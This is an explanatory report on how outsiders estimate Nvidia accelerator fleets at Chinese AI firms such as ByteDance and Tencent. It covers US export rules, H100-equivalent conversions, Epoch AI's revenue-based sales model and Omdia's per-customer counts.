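# Published estimates of Nvidia chip fleets at Chinese AI companies

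## What an estimate of a chip fleet counts

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators that leading Chinese companies use to train and run their AI models. An accelerator (AI chip, GPU) is a processor that performs many calculations in parallel. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. A firm's fleet, meaning all the accelerators it owns or can use at a given date, limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve. No large Chinese AI company publishes a full count of its Nvidia chips, so outsiders have to estimate it.

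Published estimates of a single firm's chip fleet can differ several-fold even if none of them is wrong. A reporter may learn how many chips the firm has ordered, an analyst may work out how many Nvidia delivered to it last year, and a research group may convert everything the firm owns into a common unit of computing power. All of these figures are reported as the size of the firm's fleet.

The estimates cover few companies. ByteDance runs the video apps TikTok and Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba runs online retail and a large cloud business, and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Baidu runs a search engine and has its own chip unit, Kunlunxin. These four are China's main hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. DeepSeek is an AI laboratory that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm.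 Among the start-ups, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Zhipu makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes language and video models.

### Which chips Nvidia could lawfully sell to China

The chips these firms could buy have depended on US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. Nvidia could sell its A100 freely in China until October 2022, when BIS restricted chips by their arithmetic speed and by how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then introduced the A800 and H800. These came close to the A100 and the newer H100 in arithmetic speed but exchanged data more slowly, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every accelerator available to Chinese users. BIS barred both chips in October 2023 by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20,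 which had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, an unrestricted chip from the same period, but had very fast memory.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. It reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The April requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20 in memory bandwidth or in its links to other chips. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025), this led Nvidia to plan weaker RTX PRO cards for China, with ordinary graphics memory instead of the faster stacked kind.

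President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One condition is that shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Beijing also controls imports, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

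| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China | What opened the window | What closed it, or the position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | Worldwide launch, before any US limit applied | BIS controls of October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Slower links between chips, to fit the 2022 limits | BIS revision of October 2023 |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | Much lower arithmetic speed, to fit the 2023 limits | Licence requirement of April 2025; US reversal in July 2025 |
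| RTX PRO 6000D | From 2025 | Slower memory, to fit the April 2025 limits | Little Chinese demand |
| H200 | From 15 January 2026, licence by licence | BIS rule of that date | Open on paper, with few deliveries |
| RTX PRO 5500 | From its launch in September 2026 | Workstation card within US limits | Orders placed; commercial deliveries due from early 2027 |

US rules bar sales to China of the stronger Blackwell chips. Blackwell followed the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Some sales to China are still possible, but Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing there in its outlook of 17 November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

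### From order to use

Orders are the weakest evidence of a fleet. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, and that Nvidia had warned partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of their orders. At those rates the three firms would receive a total of 150,000 to 300,000 cards, and as of October 2026 they had received none. According to 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, orders from all Chinese customers had passed 10 million by early December, while Nvidia planned to make 6 million over the next one to two years. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need, so orders may overstate even what the firms want.

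Export licences can mislead in the same way. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that US licences are understood to allow some Chinese firms up to 100,000 H200s each, most of which must stay outside the mainland. These allowances limit how many chips a firm can buy but don't show how many it has.

Delivery counts are firmer, but the company that receives the chips may not be the one that will use them. The research group Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates mainly on the revenue that chip vendors report. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, a vendor books revenue when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The servers must then be shipped to the firm that will run them, and installation can take further weeks or months. A count of deliveries therefore exceeds the number of working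 chips, and the gap is widest when a firm is buying fastest.

Estimates can also differ in whether they count chips by owner or by user. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so a start-up that trains its models entirely on Alibaba's servers would be counted as having no chips. An estimate by user would credit the start-up with every chip it rents. Both methods are defensible, but adding Alibaba's owned chips to the start-up's rented ones counts the same hardware twice.

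Renting is especially important for Chinese firms because US rules restrict what they can buy. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm that wanted Blackwell chips abroad had good reason to rent them from a non-Chinese owner. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese users can remotely access computing power equivalent to about 1.03 million H100s, more than twice its estimate for everything they have lawfully bought from foreign chipmakers. BIS has since restricted these rentals. From 19 November 2026 it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with Chinese headquarters, and operators who already do so have 90 days to obtain one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*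 (2026). This change makes it more important for estimates that include rented chips to state their date.

Estimating a parent company's fleet raises a similar difficulty. Epoch AI notes that Google's chips serve its laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its outside cloud customers, and that outsiders cannot see the split. Alibaba's chips likewise serve the Qwen researchers, the shopping sites and paying customers, so its fleet is much larger than the fleet available for training Qwen. The hedge fund High-Flyer bought thousands of A100s before it founded DeepSeek in 2023, so an estimator has to decide whether to attribute them to High-Flyer or DeepSeek.

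Estimates also differ in whether they describe a stock or a flow. A stock is the number of chips that a firm holds at a date; a flow is the number it orders, buys or receives over a period. The two are linked by simple bookkeeping:

stock at year-end = stock at the start + chips received − chips retired or lost

Blablová and Rahman cite estimates of roughly one million Nvidia chips lawfully delivered to China in 2024, which is a flow. ChinaTalk's counts of A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s add up to about 1.93 million chips sold over several years. That total only approximates a stock, because ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Since one figure covers a single year's deliveries and the other covers several years of sales, the roughly twofold difference between them is not a disagreement about China's holdings.

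### H100-equivalents

Even a perfect count of installed chips would leave out how strong they are. Estimators therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), with Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The peak is the "dense" one, which excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit figure. An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the ratios for the main chips follow from Nvidia's specifications:

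- A100: 624 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.32
- H800: 1,979 ÷ 1,979 = 1.0
- H20: 296 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.15

The A800 has the same ratio as the A100. For the Blackwell B200, ChinaTalk uses a ratio of about 2.5, which it takes from Epoch AI. The 16-bit specifications that Blablová and Rahman list give a slightly lower ratio, 2,250 ÷ 989 ≈ 2.3. Nvidia sells the B200 in server designs that run it at different speeds, which may explain the gap. For a firm with 100,000 B200s, the choice of ratio changes the estimate by about 20,000 H100e.

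A fleet's computing power depends heavily on its mix of chips. The market-research firm Omdia credited ByteDance with about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024. These would equal 230,000 H100s in computing power if all were H800s, about 132,000 if half were H800s and half H20s, and about 34,000 if all were H20s. Even an exact count of Hopper chips therefore leaves nearly a sevenfold uncertainty about computing power if the models are unknown. In ChinaTalk's national tally of lawful Nvidia sales, H20s make up 77% of the chips and 51% of the computing power, while H800s make up 6% of the chips and 26% of the power.

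A hypothetical firm shows how much estimates can differ when all these distinctions apply. It orders 200,000 H20s during a year. By December, Nvidia has delivered 150,000 of them, and 100,000 are running. The firm also has 40,000 A100s from earlier years, all in use, and rents 30,000 B200s in Malaysia.

| What the estimator counts | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered during the year | 200,000 | 30,000 |
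| Delivered during the year | 150,000 | 22,500 |
| Owned at year-end | 190,000 | 35,300 |
| Owned and installed at year-end | 140,000 | 27,800 |
| Owned or rented at year-end | 220,000 | 110,300 |

Every row is correct. An estimate that left out the rented B200s would miss 14% of the chips in the last row but 68% of the computing power.

The H100e also converts easily into total processing performance (TPP), the measure that the US regulator BIS uses to rate chips. TPP is essentially a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed, so it is under the January 2026 ceiling of 21,000, while a B200, at about 36,000, is over it. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A cluster large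 enough to materially affect an estimate of a hyperscaler's fleet is far above that threshold.

### Where the H100-equivalent misleads

The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. An H800 therefore counts the same as an H100, although it exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the H100's rate, a disadvantage in training, where thousands of chips must stay synchronised. The unit also doesn't reflect how much of the peak a user achieves. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70% to 75% of their theoretical 16-bit speed.

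Its largest distortion concerns the H20. Inference, which means running a finished model, depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data from memory to its processing units. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100, with a bandwidth of about 3,300 gigabytes per second, needs 21 milliseconds to read them once. An H20, with about 4,000, needs 17.5. The arithmetic for one token takes the H100 less than a tenth of a millisecond and the H20 about half a millisecond, so the H20 is faster for a single user.

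The H20's advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users at once, because it reads the weights once for all of them but must do the arithmetic for each one. In this simplified case, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations favour the H20 again, since the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once and is usually limited by arithmetic, so the ratio of 0.15 is a fairer guide.

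ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, but counts it as 0.15 H100s, as the other estimates do. Measured by memory bandwidth, an H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s, so 230,000 of them would equal about 279,000 H100s instead of 34,000. The lower figure is suited to estimating how large a model the fleet's owner could train, while the higher one is a better guide to how many chatbot users it could serve.

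The distortion runs the other way for the RTX PRO 5500. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's, but the card may do arithmetic considerably faster than the H20. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* explains that US rules let Nvidia sell gaming cards in China if their TPP is below 4,800. If the same ceiling applies to the RTX PRO 5500, the card could reach about 0.30 H100e, twice the H20's rating. A million of these cards could then count as two million H20s when measured in H100e, but as only 350,000 when measured by memory bandwidth.

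## Nvidia's reported sales as a limit on the total

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it has sold in China, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Anyone who knows roughly each chip's share of that revenue and its price can estimate how many Nvidia sold. Epoch AI has built a public model of this kind, and ChinaTalk takes its counts of lawful Nvidia purchases from Epoch's data. The result limits every estimate for a single firm, because ByteDance, Alibaba and all other Chinese buyers together cannot have acquired more chips through official sales (Nvidia's sales to mainland China within US export rules) than Nvidia sold there.

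### From revenue to chip counts

Epoch's model starts from the Compute revenue in Nvidia's accounts, which covers AI chips and servers but not most of the cables and switches that connect them. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

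Epoch then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia seldom gives such a breakdown, so Epoch relies mostly on what the company's executives say about each product when they present results. Finally, it divides the revenue from each model by an average price, which it takes from press reports and analysts:

chips sold = Compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

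For the H20, Epoch assumes a share of about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. Its central price is about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025. For the last quarter of that period, Nvidia published the H20 revenue itself, so no assumed share is necessary:

- Year to January 2025: $102.3 billion × 13% ≈ $13.3 billion; ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips
- Quarter to April 2025: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips

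The sum, 1.49 million, almost exactly matches the 1,495,352 H20s that ChinaTalk quotes from Epoch's data.

The resulting chip count depends heavily on the price. Epoch's price range for the H20 is $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. The same revenue would correspond to 1.24 million chips at the top of both ranges and 1.79 million at the bottom. Epoch widens its price ranges because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip.

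Epoch combines such uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch's headline estimate is the median of the results, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch could test the model against these figures. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, so its total was only about 2% too low, but its Blackwell count was 15% too low. The model is evidently better at estimating Nvidia's total sales than at dividing them among products, and the count for China depends on that division.

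Huang's figures exclude China, so they can't be used to check the H20 count directly. The closest check is a February 2025 Reuters report, cited by Epoch, in which analysts estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million and revenue from them at over $12 billion. Epoch's inputs give nearly the same result, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch used this report when it chose its prices.

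### How the model isolates China

The method for identifying Chinese purchases and its reliability both vary by chip. H20 purchases are the easiest to identify because Nvidia designed the chip for China. Epoch AI counts every H20 as a sale to a Chinese customer, although Nvidia sold about $500 million of them to a buyer outside China. At $11,400 each, that would be about 44,000 chips, or 3% of the H20 total.

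Nvidia has apparently never published revenue for the A800 or H800. Epoch infers their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was about 19% while the chips could legally be sold there, and assigns about 20% of Compute revenue to the two chips together. At Epoch's central prices, the estimated number of chips would be worth about $4.9 billion. That would be 20% of roughly $25 billion, a plausible Compute revenue for a period that ended in October 2023.

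The combined value of the A800s and H800s is better supported than the split between them. An error in the split affects the chip count much more than the estimate of computing power. If $1 billion that Epoch assigned to the H800 was actually spent on the A800, the true number of chips is about 48,000 higher than Epoch's estimate, because the A800 was much cheaper, but the computing power is only about 8,000 H100e lower.

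Chinese purchases are hardest to estimate for the A100. Nvidia sold the same A100 everywhere before the October 2022 export controls, so the buyer's country can't be inferred from the model number. Epoch assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before the controls.

| Chip | Price assumed by Epoch | Chips sold to China | H100e | How Epoch identifies Chinese purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
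| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 197,789 | 62,363 | Assumed 10–20% of sales before the controls |
| A800 | $10,000–15,000 | 121,077 | 38,175 | China's share of data-centre revenue |
| H800 | $25,000–35,000 | 116,423 | 116,423 | China's share of data-centre revenue |
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | Nvidia designed it for China |
| Total | | 1,930,641 | 440,619 | |

The counts are much less precise than they look. ChinaTalk adds about 22,000 H100e of AMD chips, for a total of just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. It attributes most of this uncertainty to the A100s.

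The A100 count is also hard to reproduce. At Epoch's central price of about $12,200, 198,000 A100s would have cost $2.4 billion. That is 21% of Nvidia's Compute revenue for the fiscal year to January 2023, and Nvidia could legally sell the A100 in China for only about two-thirds of that year. The count therefore looks too high to represent 10% to 20% of 2022 sales alone. ChinaTalk describes the count as covering purchases since the chip's launch in 2020, while Epoch describes its sales data as starting in 2022.

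This difference in dates may also explain why Epoch's own median for official Nvidia computing power in China since 2022 is lower, at 400,000 H100e. The gap is about 40,000 H100e, equivalent to about 130,000 A100s. Rounding and later revisions could also explain it, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. If the lower figure leaves out A100s from 2020 and 2021, that hardly affects the national total, but it could matter when estimating the fleet of an early buyer such as High-Flyer.

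### What Nvidia disclosed about the H20

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in sales of H20 chips that it had already delivered in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. It also reported a $4.5 billion charge, caused by the new licence requirement, for H20 stock that it no longer expected to sell and supplies that it had committed to buy. Adding the charge to the sales would count chips that Chinese firms never received.

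Two further figures show how much the licence requirement held back. According to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the company's results, Nvidia was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next. Epoch's 2025 price converts these amounts into approximate numbers of chips:

| Nvidia's figure | Amount | H20s at $11,400 each | Sold by Nvidia? |
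|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 404,000 | Yes |
| Sales blocked in the same quarter | $2.5 billion | 219,000 | No |
| Expected loss, quarter to July 2025 | $8 billion | 702,000 | No |
| Sales under the licences of August 2025 | $60 million | 5,000 | Yes |

The licence requirement therefore held back about 920,000 H20s, more than twice as many as Nvidia sold in its last normal quarter. A reporter counting Chinese demand in spring 2025 could have reached a total of well over a million chips, but Nvidia shipped fewer than a third of them.

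Official sales did not recover after Washington reversed course in July 2025. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to July. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next quarter if political obstacles disappeared. The obstacles remained, and three months later Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil, according to Fortune (2025). In its annual report for the year to January 2026 (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*), Nvidia reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August 2025 licences and said it had not yet earned anything from licensed H200 sales. Any estimate that credits Chinese firms with large official deliveries of data-centre chips in the second half of 2025 therefore conflicts with Nvidia's accounts.

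Nvidia's accounts are less informative for 2026. Nvidia (2026) assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its August and November outlooks, but these are forecasts, and a company may leave out sales it cannot predict. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and Nvidia has not published a figure for them. Even modest H200 sales would noticeably raise the total, because at Epoch's 2025 price for unrestricted Hopper chips, about $25,600, each $1 billion of H200s would add roughly 39,000 H100e, three times as many as $1 billion of H20s.

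Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*. Among new sales, only those of the H200 can have changed the total for China, although Epoch may also revise its older assumptions. A reasonable figure for official Nvidia sales up to December 2026 is therefore 400,000 to 440,000 H100e, plus any H200s that have arrived.

Epoch's published percentages for China cannot replace this total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This figure includes AMD and Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's. In October 2026, Epoch published a share of about 10%, based on customs records and China's own chip production. The 10% figure is for chips that end up in China and the 5% figure is for chips that Chinese companies own, so the difference doesn't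 mean that China's holdings doubled in 2026.

### Why revenue by billing location misleads

Nvidia's accounts also report revenue from China, but a chip count based on that figure would be too high because it includes products such as gaming cards and networking equipment. China made up about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Applying that share to the $130.5 billion of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 gives about $17 billion. Dividing that by the price of an H20 would give 1.4 million chips for the year, about 300,000 more than Epoch's method gives.

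A more basic problem is that the chips may not end up in the country listed in such a figure. Revenue by billing location is based on where Nvidia sends the invoice. If a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale appears under Singapore. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys the chips and sells finished servers to Alibaba, it appears under Taiwan. The figure for China can also include chips that end up in other countries, when a company with a Chinese billing address assembles servers for customers elsewhere.

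Nvidia's sales by location of customer headquarters don't show where its chips end up, because many of its direct customers, including distributors and server manufacturers, resell what they buy. Epoch notes that customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and that Nvidia traced 76% of their data-centre purchases to end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% would be worth up to about $10 billion, more than twice Nvidia's H20 sales in the same year. Some of these goods may have gone to Chinese firms, but the published figures don't show how many.

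The 76% is itself an estimate, because Nvidia works out who its indirect customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales records. A buyer who hides a server's real destination can therefore mislead both Nvidia and the readers of its accounts.

Epoch avoids much of this difficulty for the H20 because Nvidia designed the chip for China, which suggests where it was going regardless of the billing address. But the A800 and H800 counts depend on China's share of revenue, so any error in that share also affects them.

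### What the total rules out

The limit applies to the sum of estimates across firms. If analysts credited each of the four Chinese hyperscalers with 150,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, the total of 600,000 would exceed Epoch's count by about 160,000. It would also exceed the top of ChinaTalk's range, even though that range includes AMD's chips. At least one of the four estimates would then have to include smuggled chips or chips outside mainland China, or be wrong.

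Limits for individual chip models can be even more useful. Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s to Chinese buyers, so four firms could not each have 40,000 of them. Exporting the H800 to China became illegal in October 2023, so the Hopper chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell there in 2024 were H20s. If the 230,000 Hopper chips that Omdia attributed to ByteDance for that year all came from official sales, they amount to about 34,000 H100e. A much higher figure would require stronger chips that were either smuggled or located outside the mainland.

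The limit covers only Nvidia's main AI chips. Epoch leaves out gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and treats sales of the L40, a weaker data-centre chip, as zero. A broader count can therefore exceed 1.93 million without contradicting Epoch, which may partly explain why the market-research firm IDC puts the number of Nvidia cards in China at 2.2 million. The excluded cards could add considerably to the number of chips but less to total computing power.

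The limit also doesn't apply to every chip that Chinese firms can use. Chips that ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle, for example, count as Oracle's in Epoch's data. Nvidia records smuggled chips as sales to other buyers, usually server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its ownership data in April 2026 and shows them separately from official Chinese purchases. It estimates that they totaled 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, which may exceed all official sales to China.

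The leading AI companies' combined holdings of officially sold Nvidia chips must be below the national total, because telecom operators, carmakers and universities also buy accelerators, and some of the older chips have probably failed or gone out of use. Nvidia's revenue doesn't show how far below.

### China as a single owner

Epoch treats all Chinese customers as one owner and leaves the breakdown by company to future work. It does divide Nvidia's sales among the large American cloud companies, because it has evidence for them that it lacks for China. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated individual companies' shares of that half, and Epoch checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets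 such as servers and buildings.

Nvidia publishes no comparable share for Chinese hyperscalers. Its report for the quarter to July 2026 shows that five unnamed direct customers owed 70% of the money due from customers, and some of the five may be server manufacturers. In 2026 Nvidia also began to divide its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale" and a second category for smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, but neither category lists Chinese customers separately.

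The national total only loosely limits estimates for a single company. If ByteDance had bought 20% of all official sales, measured by computing power, it would have acquired about 88,000 H100e, and at 40%, about 176,000. Both figures are consistent with Nvidia's reported sales, so choosing between them requires evidence about individual customers.

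## Analysts' counts of chips by customer

Market-research firms sell estimates of who buys the world's servers and chips, and the press reports some of them. The best-known estimate for Chinese companies comes from Omdia, which estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024. IDC and the Taiwanese firm TrendForce have published figures for the Chinese market as a whole or for the four hyperscalers as a group.

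### How analysts assign chips to buyers

Analysts can estimate Nvidia's maximum output by counting scarce components. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, examines the supply of stacked memory and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 500,000 stacks are enough for at most 100,000 chips. Component counts show how many chips Nvidia can make at most, but not who receives them.

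Server makers have better information about buyers because they often build to order for one large customer. They typically put eight Nvidia chips in a server, so an analyst who learned that they had shipped 28,750 of these servers to ByteDance would count 230,000 chips for the company. Some research firms work closely with server makers. IDC, for example, publishes a report on Chinese AI computing with the server maker Inspur, according to the journalist 谷. Such a partner may supply good data, but it also has a commercial interest in how large the market appears.

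Omdia bases its counts on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and "supply chain intelligence", according to a Financial Times report reproduced by Today in the Markets as *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*. It also uses information from vendors and sales channels, according to Mora's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*.

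The spending figures allow a rough check on the chip counts. Omdia estimated that companies worldwide spent $229 billion on servers in 2024, including $31 billion by Microsoft, and that about 43% of server spending went to Nvidia:

- World: $229 billion × 43% ≈ $98 billion, close to Nvidia's Compute revenue of about $102 billion for the year to January 2025
- Microsoft: $31 billion × 43% ≈ $13.3 billion; ÷ 485,000 chips ≈ $27,500 per chip

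The second result is close to the $25,600 that Epoch AI assumes for an unrestricted Hopper chip in 2025. Omdia's figures are therefore consistent with each other and with Nvidia's accounts, at least for Microsoft. The same check is impossible for ByteDance, a private company that doesn't publish its capital spending. Omdia's count for ByteDance must depend more heavily on information from suppliers.

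Little else about the method is public. Omdia reserves its server and chip trackers for subscribers, and the press reports give no margin of error. Omdia's figures also aren't all independent of one another. In 2023 Omdia estimated that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s in one quarter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*, Omdia calculated that weight from its own estimate of the number of chips.

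### Omdia's customer tables

Omdia's figures for 2023 and 2024 have become public. The 2023 figures cover the H100 and H800, while the 2024 figures cover all Hopper chips, including the much weaker H20.

| Customer | 2023: H100s and H800s | 2024: all Hopper chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | More than 15,000 | About 230,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | About 230,000 |
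| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | 15,000 (Tesla only) | About 200,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| CoreWeave | 40,000 | No public figure |
| Baidu | 30,000 | No public figure |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | No public figure |

The 2023 figures come mainly from Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023). It does not give an exact number for ByteDance, but *Half a million AI cards sold by NVIDA in the third quarter* places the company above Tesla. Most of the 2024 figures come from Confino's *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (2024). DCD adds figures for xAI and Tesla, and Epoch AI adds Oracle.

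Some accounts make it unclear what period the earlier table covers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presents the numbers alongside Nvidia's sales for a single quarter. The numbers almost certainly cover the whole year, because the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's 485,000 chips in 2024 were more than triple its 2023 purchases, and three times the table's figure of 150,000 is 450,000.

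#### How accurate the counts are

A March 2025 stock-market filing by CoreWeave, an American cloud company, allows a check on Omdia's work. The company reported having 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and 53,000 at the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired some older chips and infers that it added about 44,000 H100s in 2023. Omdia's count of 40,000, published more than a year before the filing, was within about 10% of that.

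The evidence on Meta is less clear. According to Epoch AI, Meta planned in January 2024 to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted. Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, so the gap may reflect a change of plan rather than an error by Omdia. Omdia counted 2.2 times as many chips for Microsoft as for Meta, and Bloomberg's analysts support that ratio, having attributed about twice as much of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft as to Meta.

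These checks all concern American companies. For Chinese companies, Omdia's counts can be compared with an estimate of national H800 sales. Its 2023 figures for Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba add up to 105,000 chips, and adding ByteDance's brings the total above 120,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 116,000 H800s to all Chinese customers, including start-ups and telecom operators.

At least one of the two estimates must be somewhat wrong if both refer to delivered H800s. Omdia's table appeared before the end of 2023, so it may include chips that Nvidia could not deliver after the United States barred the H800 in October. Epoch may also have assigned too much of Nvidia's Chinese revenue to the cheaper A800. Moving $1 billion of that revenue from the A800 to the H800 would add about 33,000 H800s, enough to remove the contradiction. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation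 is right. The Information showed Omdia's 2023 chart to experts, who called it "directionally accurate", a fair description of its reliability.

#### What the 230,000 chips were

The 2024 figures for ByteDance and Tencent cover one year's purchases, so they exclude the A100s, A800s and H800s that the companies already owned. The Financial Times wrote that the two companies "ordered" their chips but that the American companies bought theirs. If Omdia's figures for the Chinese companies include undelivered orders, they overstate what the companies received that year.

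Omdia's public figures don't divide the 230,000 chips by model, but some articles about them name models anyway and contradict each other. TMTPost's *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (2024) calls the chips H100s and H200s. TechPowerUp calls ByteDance's chips H800s and H100s from third parties. TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* and the Financial Times say the count includes H20s, the only Hopper AI chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China that year.

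If all 230,000 of ByteDance's chips were H20s, they would be worth only about 34,000 H100e. Microsoft would then have bought about 14 times as much computing power as ByteDance, rather than twice as much. Meta, which is below ByteDance in the table, would have bought 6.5 times as much as ByteDance.

If Tencent received 50,000 H800s in 2023 and 230,000 H20s in 2024, its purchases over the two years amount to about 84,000 H100e. The H800s provide 59% of that total, although they make up less than a fifth of the chips. Any smuggled H100s among the 2024 purchases would raise the total considerably.

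#### How the counts fit China's total

ByteDance and Tencent together account for 460,000 chips in Omdia's table. If these were all H20s delivered by Nvidia, they would be about 42% of the 1.09 million H20s that Epoch's method gives for the year to January 2025. That share is large but believable for two of China's biggest internet companies.

ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises a lower estimate of the national total by the Chinese magazine Caijing. Caijing added up investment by large technology companies, telecom operators and local governments, and concluded that China gained about 700,000 H20s in 2024. On that estimate, the two customers in Omdia's count would have taken 66% of them. SemiAnalysis estimated more than 1 million, but Caijing reported that most Chinese industry insiders did not find that figure credible.

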